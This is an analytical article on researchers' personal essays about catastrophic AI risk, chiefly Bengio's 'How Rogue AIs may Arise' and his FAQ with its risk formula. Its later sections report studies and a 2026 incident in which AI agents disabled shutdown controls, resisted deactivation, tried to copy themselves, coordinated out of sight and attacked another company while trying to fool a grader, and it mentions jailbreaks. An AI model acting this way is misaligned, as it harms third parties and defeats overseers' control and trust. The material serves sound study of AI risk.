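# Senior machine learning researchers' personal essays on catastrophic AI risk

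## How machine learning research is normally published, and what the essays argue about

Since 2023, a small number of senior machine learning researchers have argued about catastrophic AI risk on their own websites instead of in journals or at conferences. Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, develops programs that get better at a task by finding patterns in examples. Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm to a large fraction of humanity, and some authors include the loss of democracy and human rights. The best-known texts are by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose posts describe how people could lose control of an AI system and respond to colleagues who doubt this could happen. Other researchers share only part of this worry. One disputes a single step of the usual argument, and another worries at least as much about which humans will control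 AI systems.

The researchers publish these personal essays on sites they control, without an editor or referees. They made their careers under a quite different publishing system.

### From preprint to acceptance

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the largest. Many authors first upload the manuscript to arXiv, a free online archive. Its moderators check that a submission looks like research and is in the right subject category, but not that it is correct. Anyone can read and cite the uploaded manuscript, called a preprint, and the authors can replace it whenever they like. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors, went up on a Friday in February, and a second version with repaired web links followed on the Monday.

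The authors also send the manuscript to a conference for peer review, in which other researchers assess a text before a journal or conference accepts it. The organisers assign several referees, who each write a report and give a score. At the large conferences the referees are not supposed to know who the authors are, though they can usually find out by searching for the preprint, and the authors never learn who the referees were. The authors reply to the reports, the referees may change their scores, and a more senior researcher weighs the reports and recommends a decision. The leading conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Researchers commonly revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference, so a rejection often does little more than delay the paper by some months.

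Bengio has published some of his work both as an essay and as a refereed paper. In an August 2024 post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he asked whether an AI could come with a mathematical guarantee that it is very unlikely to take a harmful action. The technical paper on the same idea, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where referees had theorems to check. In the post, Bengio also argues that the law should require safety tests of AI systems, a policy claim that referees of a mathematical paper would have little reason to examine.

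Most accepted papers report a new result, but a position paper, which argues for a view, can go through review like any other paper. So arguing for a view did not by itself keep these essays out of peer review. In October 2023, according to the publication Obsolete, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, were first authors on a position paper about the irreversible loss of human control over AI.

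### What review supplies

Peer review does three jobs, and the essays lack them to different degrees.

The most obvious function of peer review is selection. A large conference receives thousands of manuscripts, far more than anyone can read, and referees decide which ones appear in the programme. On a personal site, the author alone decides what is worth reading.

Peer review corrects a paper when a referee finds a hole in a proof or asks for a missing comparison, and the authors must fix the problem or explain why they need not. Essayists can seek similar criticism voluntarily. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in an essay on whether more intelligent systems behave more consistently, thanked four people for help with the experimental design or comments on drafts, published his data and analysis code, and listed several ways his conclusion could mislead. That is more than many accepted papers offer,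 but he chose the four people himself and did not have to satisfy them.

A referee might have caught a small discrepancy between two of Bengio's posts. In June 2023, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In August, his *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gave the same range with 90% confidence, but for human-level AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may regard the two milestones as nearly the same, since he holds that human-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman intelligence. He thanked fifteen people at the end of the August post, but it doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy hardly damages his argument, but it does show that friendly readers and referees look for different things.

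Criticism also arrives after publication, much of it on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a contributor named Jakub found Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable and made in good faith, but too weak to support his conclusions. If a referee had made the same criticism, Sohl-Dickstein would have had to answer it before publication. Essays also receive uneven attention on the forum. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the essayists, posts links to his essays there under the name jsteinhardt. His forecast of AI in 2030 received 43 comments, while his October 2023 essay on how an AI's own drives and human misuse combine into one danger received none.

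Acceptance also gives a public signal of quality. Few people can check a proof about neural networks, but anyone can see that NeurIPS accepted the paper. This is venue endorsement, the credibility that a text gains because a journal or conference accepted it. Endorsement and correction don't always go together. An accepted paper may contain an error that every referee missed, and a preprint that three good colleagues have checked closely may have no endorsement. An essay on a personal site has no venue endorsement, so readers have to judge it by the argument and the author's name.

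### The vocabulary of the dispute

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. An agent told to arrange a trip looks up the trains, compares the prices and buys the ticket, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. In 2023 the standard example was Auto-GPT, a program that had a language model work towards a goal in repeated steps. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, took it as evidence that people could easily turn systems with little or no agency into goal-driven ones.

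Misalignment is a mismatch between what people intend an AI to do and what it pursues. For example, a programmer might ask a model to make a program pass its tests, and the model might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. This follows the instruction literally but leaves the program no better. Computer scientist Boaz Barak's essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), published on Windows on Theory, describes failures of this kind as common in current models.

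An instrumental goal is a subgoal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that helps achieve many other goals. More computing power makes almost any hard problem easier, so a system trying to solve one has a reason to acquire computers even though nobody told it to. Bengio gives the extreme example of an AI that uses most of the planet as a computer.

Wireheading is gaining reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. The word comes from experiments in which researchers ran a wire into an animal's brain so that pressing a lever gave it pleasure. The animal stopped eating and drinking and pressed the lever until it died. Developers train many AI systems with a numerical reward, and a system able to alter that number could score perfectly while neglecting its job. The fear is what it might then do to people who tried to take the reward away.

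Bengio defines a rogue AI as an autonomous AI whose behaviour could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humans, and a superhuman AI as one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. A superhuman AI need not be rogue, but he is concerned that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would not be.

The usual argument puts these pieces together, and the clearest short version comes from someone who doubts it. As Sohl-Dickstein lays it out, it has four steps:

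1. Researchers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by the researchers or by the machines themselves, will produce machines much more intelligent than any person or institution.
3. Such machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have.
4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the result will be disastrous, because seizing power and resources is a useful intermediate step towards almost anything.

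He uses an old example from the field. The owner of a paperclip company tells a very powerful AI to maximise production, and the AI overthrows the world's governments and covers the Earth in paperclip factories.

The essayists disagree about different steps of the argument. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 was largely about when the first step would happen; he had earlier put human-level AI decades to centuries away. Sohl-Dickstein disputes the third step. He suspects that more intelligent systems become less consistent in what they pursue, which would make their failures look more like industrial accidents than attempts at conquest. Barak, on Windows on Theory, observes that current models' failures still have something to do with the task they were given, and that the models mostly do not pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing another. He does not rule out that this could change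 as models improve.

Other catastrophic scenarios do not require misalignment. Bengio's simplest is a person who wants to kill a great many people and has access to a recipe for a rogue AI. Barak's list includes a government that uses obedient AI systems to dismantle a democracy. Refuting the third step above would not rule out either scenario, so the term "AI risk" is too broad to identify what the essayists disagree about.

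The underlying disagreement is about method. Sohl-Dickstein regards the four steps as a chain of untested assumptions, about as likely to come true as any other specific story about the future. He wants researchers to find things to measure instead of basing their fears on clever arguments. Bengio agrees that AI researchers prefer controlled experiments, but replies, in effect, that nobody has any experience with machines more capable than people, and that waiting for data could mean waiting until irreversible damage is done. He would reason more as social scientists do and take precautions in the meantime. Both positions are respectable, but they require different evidence. This matters for publication too, because referees in an experimental field have much more practice judging experiments than forecasts.

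### Spring 2023 and the people who wrote

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, came out in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Mannie (2023) in the Canadian outlet Global News. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Later that month, at least 1,000 technology leaders and AI experts, including Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of anything more powerful. By his own account, Bengio had at first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but he grew more and more impressed over the following month or two. At the end of May, a one-sentence statement called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the heads of other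 top AI laboratories, according to Obsolete. The essays gave reasons for concern, which the statement was too short to include.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, a research institute there. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He lists the award on the title page of his testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). LawZero (2025), a nonprofit he founded, calls him the most-cited AI researcher in the world. LawZero has an interest in saying so, but citation counts are public and easy to check. Bengio has used his site both to publish warnings and to propose the Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. He introduced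 the proposal in *AI Scientists* and developed it in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

The three prize-winners disagree about catastrophic AI risk. LeCun, who built up Facebook's AI research laboratory, is the most prominent sceptic. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls him a friend and mentions their many debates. Hinton sides with Bengio but made his case mainly in talks and interviews, so he appears in the essays mainly when others cite him. Bengio, for instance, credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge with the point that computers can share what they have learned with one another far faster than people can by speaking.

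Jascha Sohl-Dickstein was a senior staff research scientist at Google Brain, a Google AI laboratory, when he wrote his essay. He co-invented diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. According to its subtitle, his blog is for ideas "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic to turn into an academic paper". Steinhardt was a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023), a post on his blog, Bounded Regret, he predicted what large AI models would be able to do by 2030. In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (Steinhardt, 2023), on the same blog, he turned the prediction into four stories of catastrophe.

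The remaining three work at the companies that build the most capable systems. Barak is a Harvard professor known for his work on the theory of computation who also works at OpenAI, though he writes that the opinions in his essay are his own. Jakub Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI, co-founded and runs its competitor Anthropic. Their standing comes partly from their knowledge of unreleased models and their stake in the outcome.

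The table lists the main essays up to July 2026 in order of appearance.

| Date | Author | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Sohl-Dickstein | *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* | Whether smarter systems act more consistently |
| 7 May 2023 | Bengio | *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* | AI without goals of its own |
| 22 May 2023 (23 May in one catalogue) | Bengio | *How Rogue AIs may Arise* | Routes to a rogue AI |
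| 7 June 2023 | Steinhardt | *What will GPT-2030 look like?* | Forecast of capabilities |
| 24 June 2023 | Bengio | *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* | Answers to common objections |
| 12 August 2023 | Bengio | *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* | His change of mind, and why colleagues disagree |
| 31 October 2023 | jsteinhardt | *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* | Misalignment and misuse together |
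| 10 November 2023 | Steinhardt | *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives: Four Vignettes* | Four stories of catastrophe |
| Early 2024 | Bengio | *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* | Cautious prediction as a safety method |
| 9 July 2024 | Bengio | *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* | Replies to sceptics |
| 29 August 2024 | Bengio | *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* | Blocking actions that are too likely to do harm |
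| 13 July 2026 | Barak, on Windows on Theory | *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* | Ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly |

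## Bengio's "How Rogue AIs may Arise" (May 2023)

Two months after he signed the letter asking for a pause, Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post on how people might lose control of an AI system. He thought scientists were arguing about such catastrophes without being clear how one could happen, so the first half of the post sets out numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. The second half describes four routes to a dangerous system and proposes ways to make them less likely.

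### Definitions, hypotheses and claims

Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as a system that could do catastrophic harm, whether or not it has ever harmed anyone. He also defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, tries to achieve them and is able to act. These goals can be subgoals it works out for a task someone gave it, so a system can be autonomous while doing what it was asked. He thinks the most dangerous case is an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce.

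The rest of the argument has five steps.

| Step | What Bengio asserts | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Human-level intelligence is possible, because brains are biological machines | Agreement among biologists that the brain is a complex machine |
| Hypothesis 2 | A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people | The advantages of digital hardware |
| Claim 1 | People could build an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligent AI | Both hypotheses, and existing training methods |
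| Claim 2 | Such an AI is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere | The two definitions |
| Claim 3 | People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles of superintelligence | Claims 1 and 2, and the difficulty of alignment |

Hypothesis 1 is modest. To reject it, Bengio writes, one would have to believe in a supernatural ingredient of intelligence or give up computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of computations that could run on many kinds of hardware. But the hypothesis implies only that human-level AI is possible, not that anyone knows how to build it, and Bengio is careless about the difference. When he turns to Hypothesis 2, he restates Hypothesis 1 as if it meant that researchers already understand the principles. Claim 3, however, holds only once people know those principles.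 A few lines later he writes that finding the recipe for a rogue AI "is only a matter of time, according to Claim 3", though Claim 3 implies nothing about time.

He gives two main reasons for Hypothesis 2. Copies of a program can run on any number of computers and pool what they learn, and engineers already train large networks across many machines this way. Computers can also take in text far faster than people, enough to read the whole internet. Bengio admits that the brain has advantages too, because it evolved ways of learning that AI systems lack. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, whereas a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors of the kind used to train a large language model draws about a million. He sees this as a freedom that engineers have and evolution did not. One could also read it as a sign of how inefficient the machines were, since they used some 80,000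 times the power and in 2023 still fell short of people at many tasks.

Claim 1 is that a superintelligent system could also have goals. Developers can already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program earns rewards for doing well, and Bengio sees no reason why a superintelligent system would be different. He expects people to state goals in ordinary language, which would let almost anyone give such a system a malicious goal.

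Claim 2 is close to true by definition. If a system is more capable than everyone and nothing in its goals guarantees that it will respect human needs, it could do catastrophic harm, which is all "potentially rogue" means. In Bengio's example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population because the instructions were unclear about what counted as harm and humans were the main obstacle. The example is odd because the AI is assumed to understand people better than they understand each other, so it would surely know that nobody wanted the virus. The more worrying possibility is that a system knows what people meant and pursues something else.

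Bengio himself raises the objection to Claim 2 that harm is possible but not certain, and that researchers may learn to align AI systems well enough. He agrees, but answers that they haven't learned how yet, and that a large gap in power between an AI and people could turn a slight misalignment into serious harm. He also raises the objection to Claim 3 that people may not build a rogue AI even if they could. He grants this too, and answers with the four routes.

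Together, the three claims establish that people who knew how to build superintelligence could build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. They fall far short of showing that people probably will, and Bengio gives no probability for any step. Whether the danger is likely depends on the routes, which he argues much more loosely.

### A person who builds one on purpose

The fastest route to a rogue AI requires only one person with the skill, the means and the desire to kill a great many people. Bengio lists what might drive someone to do this, including anger at injustice, hatred spread by conspiracy theories or cults, and psychosis. Such people exist today, but they are somewhat rare and generally can't do catastrophic damage. A published recipe for a rogue AI, together with cheap enough hardware, would make that damage possible. A nuclear bomb, by comparison, takes enormous capital and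 expertise to build, and destroys a single city or region.

Bengio cites ChatGPT as evidence. OpenAI had trained it to avoid racist, insulting or violent speech, but within a few months users had found prompts that bypassed those restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking. He expects cheaper hardware and freely available models to let any hacker write their own instructions for a powerful system.

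The jailbreaks are good evidence that people can get around a developer's restrictions, but much weaker evidence that one person could get hold of a superintelligent system. By Bengio's own figures, training even a 2023 language model took a cluster that hardly any individual could afford. The route becomes plausible if a company trains the system and then publishes it, so that the attacker only has to run it. The risk then depends heavily on what companies release. It also depends on whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one, which Bengio discusses in his FAQ a month later.

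Solving alignment in the narrow sense, so that a system does exactly what its user wants, would not remove this risk, because a user might want mass murder.

### Goals that nobody asked for

Bengio calls the danger from instrumental goals broader and less well understood. Armed forces or companies may find that their systems perform better with more autonomy, and a system that chooses its own intermediate steps may choose a harmful one. He imagines a military AI told to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure. It concludes that it needs more experience and data, comes to treat the enemy population as an obstacle, and does things its commanders never intended. He takes such stories from the AI safety literature and offers no case of a real system behaving this way.

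The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents would come to share the same instrumental goals, including survival, whatever their final goals. Later work suggests that this is only partly right. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an analysis by Gallow supports a tendency for agents to preserve their desires and to prefer choices that leave more choices open later, but no tendency towards self-preservation. This fits Bengio's argument fairly well at this point, because the subgoal he says naturally arises is understanding and controlling one's environment, which is largely a matter of keeping options open. It fits less well with the two routes that follow, where he needs survival to become the system's main goal.

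Bengio also advises developers never to design a survival instinct into an AI. Evolution gave one to every animal, he writes, and that was tolerable only because no single animal could destroy much. He worries about colleagues who would like to build human-like machines with emotions or even consciousness. But leaving out the instinct may not be enough. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reviews experiments by the AI company Anthropic and the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research, in which agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin argues that they did this because they were pursuing a goal and had tools and some awareness of their situation, not because they had an instinct to survive. The experimenters used adversarial conditions, so we can't infer from the results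 how often agents would do such things in ordinary work.

### Wireheading, addicts and corporations

The third route is wireheading. Bengio suspects that once an AI controls its own reward, it could put maintaining that reward above everything else, including any rules people gave it to prevent harm. He explains this with two analogies.

One of Bengio's analogies is addiction. Evolution gave animals rewards such as pleasure because seeking pleasure usually helped them to survive and reproduce, but drugs provide pleasure without that benefit. Bengio calls the reward the letter of the law and its purpose the spirit, and the example shows how a learner can satisfy the first without the second. But an addict is a poor model of a dangerous AI, because addiction tends to make people and animals less capable. The laboratory animal that presses a lever for reward starves beside it and doesn't try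 to secure its supply. To do that, a system would have to care about its reward far into the future and plan how to protect it, and nothing in the analogy suggests that it would. Bengio notes that addiction is self-destructive, but he doesn't explain why wireheading would lead an AI to harm others.

Bengio's comparison with corporations supports his argument more strongly. Society wants companies to supply useful goods and services without doing harm. That goal is hard to specify, so their legal goal is in effect to maximise profit within the rules. Companies then look for loopholes. They form monopolies until there are antitrust laws, and pollute until there are environmental laws. Sometimes they keep polluting even then, because the fine is smaller than the profit. They also lobby governments to change the rules in their favour, which Bengio sees as a form of wireheading because the company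 is influencing its own objective.

A corporation is a good example of harm without malice. It can pollute rivers without any employee wanting it to, and many employees may not see what the company as a whole is doing. The example also supports Bengio's point about power, since a large firm can find and exploit loopholes that a small one can't. Faking the accounts would be closer to wireheading than lobbying is, because it raises the reported profit without changing the business, while a company that gets a favourable law still has to sell something to make its profit.

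The bigger difficulty is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order or go to the police, and courts can break the company up. These checks often work late and badly, but humanity has survived centuries of corporations. Bengio responds by imagining corporations that are smarter than any existing firm and can act without people. That removes the checks along with most of what makes the analogy familiar, so we can no longer infer much about the outcome from our experience with real companies.

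The reference list in an older copy of the post includes a book on group agency by Christian List and Philip Pettit, but Bengio never cited it in the text, and the current version omits it. The comparison assumes that a group can itself be an agent, and the book is the only work on either version's list that addresses whether this is true.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the post for a general audience in 2023, replaced wireheading with a simpler problem. Developers have to measure a goal to train a system towards it, and many things people value are hard to measure. For example, a company might train a system to keep users scrolling and end up with addicted users. This version is less dramatic than Bengio's, but it doesn't require the AI to seize control, and it's easier to defend.

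### Competition that selects for autonomy

The last route Bengio describes could produce a rogue AI without anyone intending to kill people or making a particular mistake. Companies and countries compete to build more powerful systems, while thousands or even millions of researchers and hackers make small changes to code and prompts. People keep and share the versions that work best. Bengio expects those to be the more autonomous ones, because a system that acts on its own can gather information and learn faster. It can also deceive people better, at first on behalf of whoever set its goals. If one of these systems discovered something like wireheading, and its own survival became its main goal, the result would be a powerful and potentially rogue AI.

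Evolution is a useful comparison because it explains how an outcome can arise that nobody chose. Each company may prefer a cautious industry and still add autonomy to its products because its competitors have. The comparison is weaker as a guide to which traits selection would favour. In nature, an animal that survives and breeds passes on its traits whether or not anybody likes them. AI systems in 2023 spread because people copied them, and people can select for obedience as well as power, as farmers have done with cattle for thousands of years. Changes to AI systems also aren't random, since engineers usually make them for a reason. For the process to resemble natural selection, AI systems would have to copy themselves, or obedience would have to be so hard to check that buyers couldn't select for it. The second seems the more realistic worry, because a system that deceives its users may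 look obedient.

### The remedies

Besides more research, Bengio's most concrete proposal is a ban on giving autonomy and agency to powerful AI systems, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", which he calls a good start. The ban would need national laws and an international treaty. He thinks the United States, China and Russia might accept such a treaty because a rogue AI would endanger everyone, and he compares it to the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Research in low-risk areas such as medicine and climate science could continue. He would also ban lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks the safest AI would have no agency at all, an idea he develops in other posts.

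If people can turn a language model into an agent as easily as Bengio took Auto-GPT to show, the ban would be very easy to break, because it forbids only the agent and leaves the powerful model on sale. An effective ban would probably have to restrict access to the models too.

Bengio proposes sweeping social reforms to reduce the number of people who might deliberately build a rogue AI. He wants enough food and health care for everyone, much less inequality, mental health care worldwide, schools that teach compassion and critical thinking, and a political system without wars. He also hopes that AI may one day help design economies that depend less on competition. There are already good reasons to want most of this, but his first route to rogue AI requires only one or a few genocidal people. Halving the number of such people would therefore help only a little, and no education system will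 reduce that number to zero.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and consider a world dictatorship that watches every citizen second by second. Bengio cites Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" for this idea and rejects it. In the earliest text he wrote only that humanity must avoid paths that would destroy democracy and human rights. He later added that surveillance would not work, because a government in control of a centralised AI would focus on keeping its power and neglect preventing catastrophe. This is a better reason than the first, since it doesn't ask the reader to weigh freedom against extinction. It still doesn't explain how a free society would find the one person with the recipe, and Bengio ends by leaving it to humanity to balance such risks and values.

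### A blog post built like a paper

The labels usefully make Bengio's argument easier to criticize. A reader can see that Claim 2 doesn't depend on either hypothesis, and can see what does depend on Hypothesis 2. But the post has no experiment or formal proof, and Bengio answers only mild objections, both of which amount to saying that a possible harm may not happen. He doesn't consider, for instance, whether greater intelligence would give a system overwhelming power, or whether a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently.

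The essay's current version has eight references: three preprints, one book, and four papers from journals or conference proceedings. They don't always support the claims that need it most. Two show that engineers can train networks across many machines, which few readers would doubt. Bengio links to Wikipedia for the statement that two decades of research suggest alignment is difficult. He cites only a 2023 preprint, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in his account of evolutionary pressure.

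### What happened by 2026

In May 2023 Bengio wrote that language models had little or no agency. By 2026 companies were selling agents that write and deploy software, browse the web and carry out long office tasks, though he had wanted governments to ban building such systems. This fits his prediction that competition would favour autonomy, although companies added it deliberately, without needing an accidental mutation.

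Researchers can now test AI models for instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office and engineering tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system shut it down. The agent could either save a copy and ask for an extension or disable the shutdown controls. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

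The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't conclude that the agents were planning against people, and some of the shortcuts were ordinary rule-breaking with little connection to survival or power. But the results support a weak form of Bengio's claim, because current agents sometimes break the rules to finish a task, mostly when they can't finish it honestly.

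Something similar happened outside an experiment of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI later invited two researchers from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

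The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as are perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks in the benchmark. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could simply have handed in their answers.

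This is a clear case of an unintended subgoal. OpenAI asked the agents to exploit a specific weakness in one program, and they ended up attacking another company. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, so unclear instructions don't explain it, unlike in Bengio's climate example. A few raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, an automated analysis linked 97 to an interest in the scorer and 66 to a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, many agents were also gathering resources that might be useful later, much as the theory predicts.

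The incident also looks partly like wireheading, since the agents put great effort into the system that graded them. But they were trying to pass a test, and they showed little sign of trying to protect a stream of reward from people. Survival was not their top goal either, since several agents risked or gave up their own chance of success to gain information for the others. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, calls this focus on collective effort one of the most striking parts of the report. At least for single agents, this behavior does not match Bengio's picture of a system that will do anything to keep itself going.

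The setting limits how far the result generalises. The agents were assigned to hack, with the usual safeguards against it switched off, and about 95% of those in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI set its terms and the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

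The investigators' views go further than their joint report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents could soon keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explanation seems better supported, but it's hardly reassuring, because Bengio's second route requires only that a system try very hard to complete a task. The explanation doesn't show how harm to one company would lead to harm on a catastrophic scale, a step Cotra reaches by extrapolation.

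The investigation also did not cover what in training caused the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The causes matter most for Bengio's argument, because he thinks that harmful subgoals come from pursuing almost any goal with enough intelligence and freedom. But one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. If specific training produced the behaviour, different training might remove it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI. Shortly before the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs,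 and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

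## Bengio's "FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks" (June 2023)

The May post left open how likely a catastrophe was. In his FAQ a month later, Bengio proposed a way to estimate the likelihood and answered objections he had been hearing. He wrote the FAQ as 22 questions from someone who thinks nobody needs to worry about very powerful AI, with answers from a worried colleague, and added a 23rd question after publication. He explains that he wanted to clarify the arguments for himself first, because he would really like to be convinced that there was nothing to worry about.

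The dialogue form suits Bengio, who had recently changed his mind. When the sceptic asks how anyone could write safety rules for a technology nobody understands yet, Bengio's answer begins, "I used to think exactly like this". Other answers open with "Very true" or "I wish you were right". But the sceptic speaks only once per objection, so nobody challenges a weak answer. Bengio thanks 22 people for feedback on the draft but doesn't say whether any of them still disagreed.

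A few questions are about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and whether such uncertain risks deserve attention. Bengio returned to both in 2024. Most of the other questions are about what he calls "superdangerous" AI, a superhuman AI that would seriously threaten humanity if it had the wrong goals. The relevant skills include strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technology. The definition usefully separates a system's abilities from its goals, so a superdangerous system might never hurt anybody.

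### The poll and its formula

Before the first question and again at the end, Bengio asks readers, especially AI and policy experts, to estimate the probabilities of four events. For all four, readers are to assume that society makes no relevant changes to its regulations or structure. He thinks people can judge well-defined events one at a time more easily than they can guess the chance of a catastrophe directly.

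| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford |
| B | Given A, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded |
| C | Given A, someone instructs such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned |
| D | Given A, and B or C, existing defensive measures protect people from catastrophe |

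He then combines the four probabilities:

risk = PA × [1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)] × (1 − PD)

The part in square brackets is the chance that B, C or both happen. It is one minus the product of the chance that nobody does B and the chance that nobody does C. PD is the chance that the defences suffice, so 1 − PD is the chance that they fail.

Suppose a reader gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.5, and is 90% confident in the defences. The chance of B or C is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 3.5%. If the reader's confidence in the defences drops to 50%, the risk rises to 17.5%. Even if A, B and C were certain, 90% confidence in the defences would keep the risk at 10%. The answer in this example therefore depends mostly on event D, which is as much about public health, policing and computer security as about AI. Bengio warns that the poll requires expertise in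 several fields.

The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't. If superhuman AI became cheap and easy to get, both malice and carelessness would become more likely. If the two overlapped completely, so that B happened only when C did, the chance of B or C would be 0.5 and the risk would fall from 3.5% to 2.5%. If they never happened together, the risk would rise to 4.5%. This is a flaw, but it matters little compared with the uncertainty about D.

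The missing deadline is a bigger problem. Event A has to happen within ten years, but B and C have no time limit, and given enough users and enough years, B becomes close to certain. Bengio's own example supports this, since in 2023 someone had already told an AI agent called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, which he describes as a joke for now. If B is certain, the bracket equals one whatever the probability of C, so misalignment matters to the calculation only where it affects the defences.

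In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. In the example above, a technical solution that reduced C to zero would lower the risk from 3.5% to 2%. If B were certain, the solution would lower the risk only by strengthening the defences.

Event A is also limited to systems that a midsize company could afford, so the formula leaves out any rogue AI that only the richest companies could build. For someone who worries mainly about those companies, the result is at best part of the total risk.

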